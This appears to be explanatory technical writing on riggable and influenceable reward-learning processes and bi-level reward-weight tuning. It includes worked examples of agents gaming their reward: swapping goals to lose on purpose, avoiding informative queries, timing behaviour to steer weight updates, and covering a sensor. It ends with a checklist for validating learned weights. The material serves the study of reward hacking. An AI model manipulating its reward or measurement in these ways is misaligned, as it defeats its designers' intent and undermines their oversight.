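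A process can pass this test and still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is not riggable on average. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. A process is safer if its reward depends only on facts the agent cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

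They also trained agents on the career example in a small grid. When both parents would always say doctor, the agent avoided them and went for the banker's money. Because it hadn't asked, it still treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so the policy's value appeared to be 4.9, when its value under the correct reward was −0.1.

A bi-level method computes its weights from the agent's attempts, so the agent's behaviour influences its later reward. Whether the agent can gain from this depends on how far ahead the learner assigns credit. For example, with a torque weight of 0.1, the three-behaviour robot gets a return of 4.7 from walking and 8.8 from sprinting. If the outer loop raises the torque weight to 1 after any failure, those returns fall to 2 and −2.

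An ordinary inner loop treats each attempt separately. It prefers sprinting, the robot fails, the weight rises and the robot learns to walk, as the designer intended. A learner that maximised the total over three attempts would behave differently:

| Behaviour over three attempts | Total combined return |
|---|---|
| Sprint, walk, walk | 8.8 + 2 + 2 = 12.8 |
| Walk, walk, walk | 4.7 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 14.1 |
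| Walk, walk, sprint | 4.7 + 4.7 + 8.8 = 18.2 |

The best plan is to walk while failure would still change the weights, and then sprint on the last attempt.

The concern therefore applies when a single attempt continues through several weight updates, or when something selects policies by their total reward across updates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how the second case can arise in population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their policies. The outer loop can then directly select for policies that change the data they later receive, even if no individual learner plans that far ahead.

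Selecting by a fixed task criterion removes the gain from steering the weights. In the robot example, walking on all three attempts scores 3, and sprinting on any of them scores at most 2, whatever the weights. Gupta and colleagues use a fixed outer objective of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues compare a reward sealed in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't change, with one that somebody, possibly the agent itself, will write in an hour.

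A fixed criterion doesn't help if the agent can tamper with the measurement, for example by covering a sensor. It also protects less if people revise it while the agent is still learning. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify during a run will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who notices a missing condition should therefore stop the run, change the criterion and train a new policy from scratch, so that no policy gains from having influenced the change.

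### Checking the weights before reuse

The designer should freeze the weights before running these checks, along with the discount factor if the outer loop learned it. The checks most likely to rule the weights out come first.

1. **Fresh seeds.** Train at least five new policies and score each on 200 new attempts. Do the same with the task reward alone and with a few randomly drawn sets of weights. If random weights do as well, the search added nothing.
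2. **A second learner.** Repeat the test with another algorithm, and then with the original one for twice as long. Vary the robot's mass and starting position too. If only the original setup works, treat the weights as part of that setup and don't publish them as a general reward.
3. **Each term removed in turn.** Set one weight to zero, retrain and compare the scores. Try removing similar terms together as well, since one may stand in for another. With nine terms and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for each, at least one will seem to matter by accident 37 per cent of the time. Repeat any surprising result.
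4. **Changes of sign.** List every weight whose sign differs from what the designer intended, and map where the sign changes if the weights depend on the state. The cause may be a coding error, a misleading heuristic or a useful restriction that the outer loop has reversed. Correct an error in the code itself instead of leaving a negative weight to hide it.
5. **Behaviour.** Watch a random sample of successful attempts, plus those with the highest combined reward, where exploits are most likely to appear. Include policies from the second learner, which may exploit the reward in a different way.
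6. **Measures never used in the search.** Choose these monitors before training and look at them last. If one of them leads to a change of weights, choose a new one for the next version.

The robot dog's reward has nine terms, so five runs for each of the two learners and five for each removed term make 55 runs. Xie and colleagues give an hour and a half as the upper limit for one run, so all 55 would take at most three and a half days on one graphics card. The comparisons with random weights, longer training and changed environments would take extra time.
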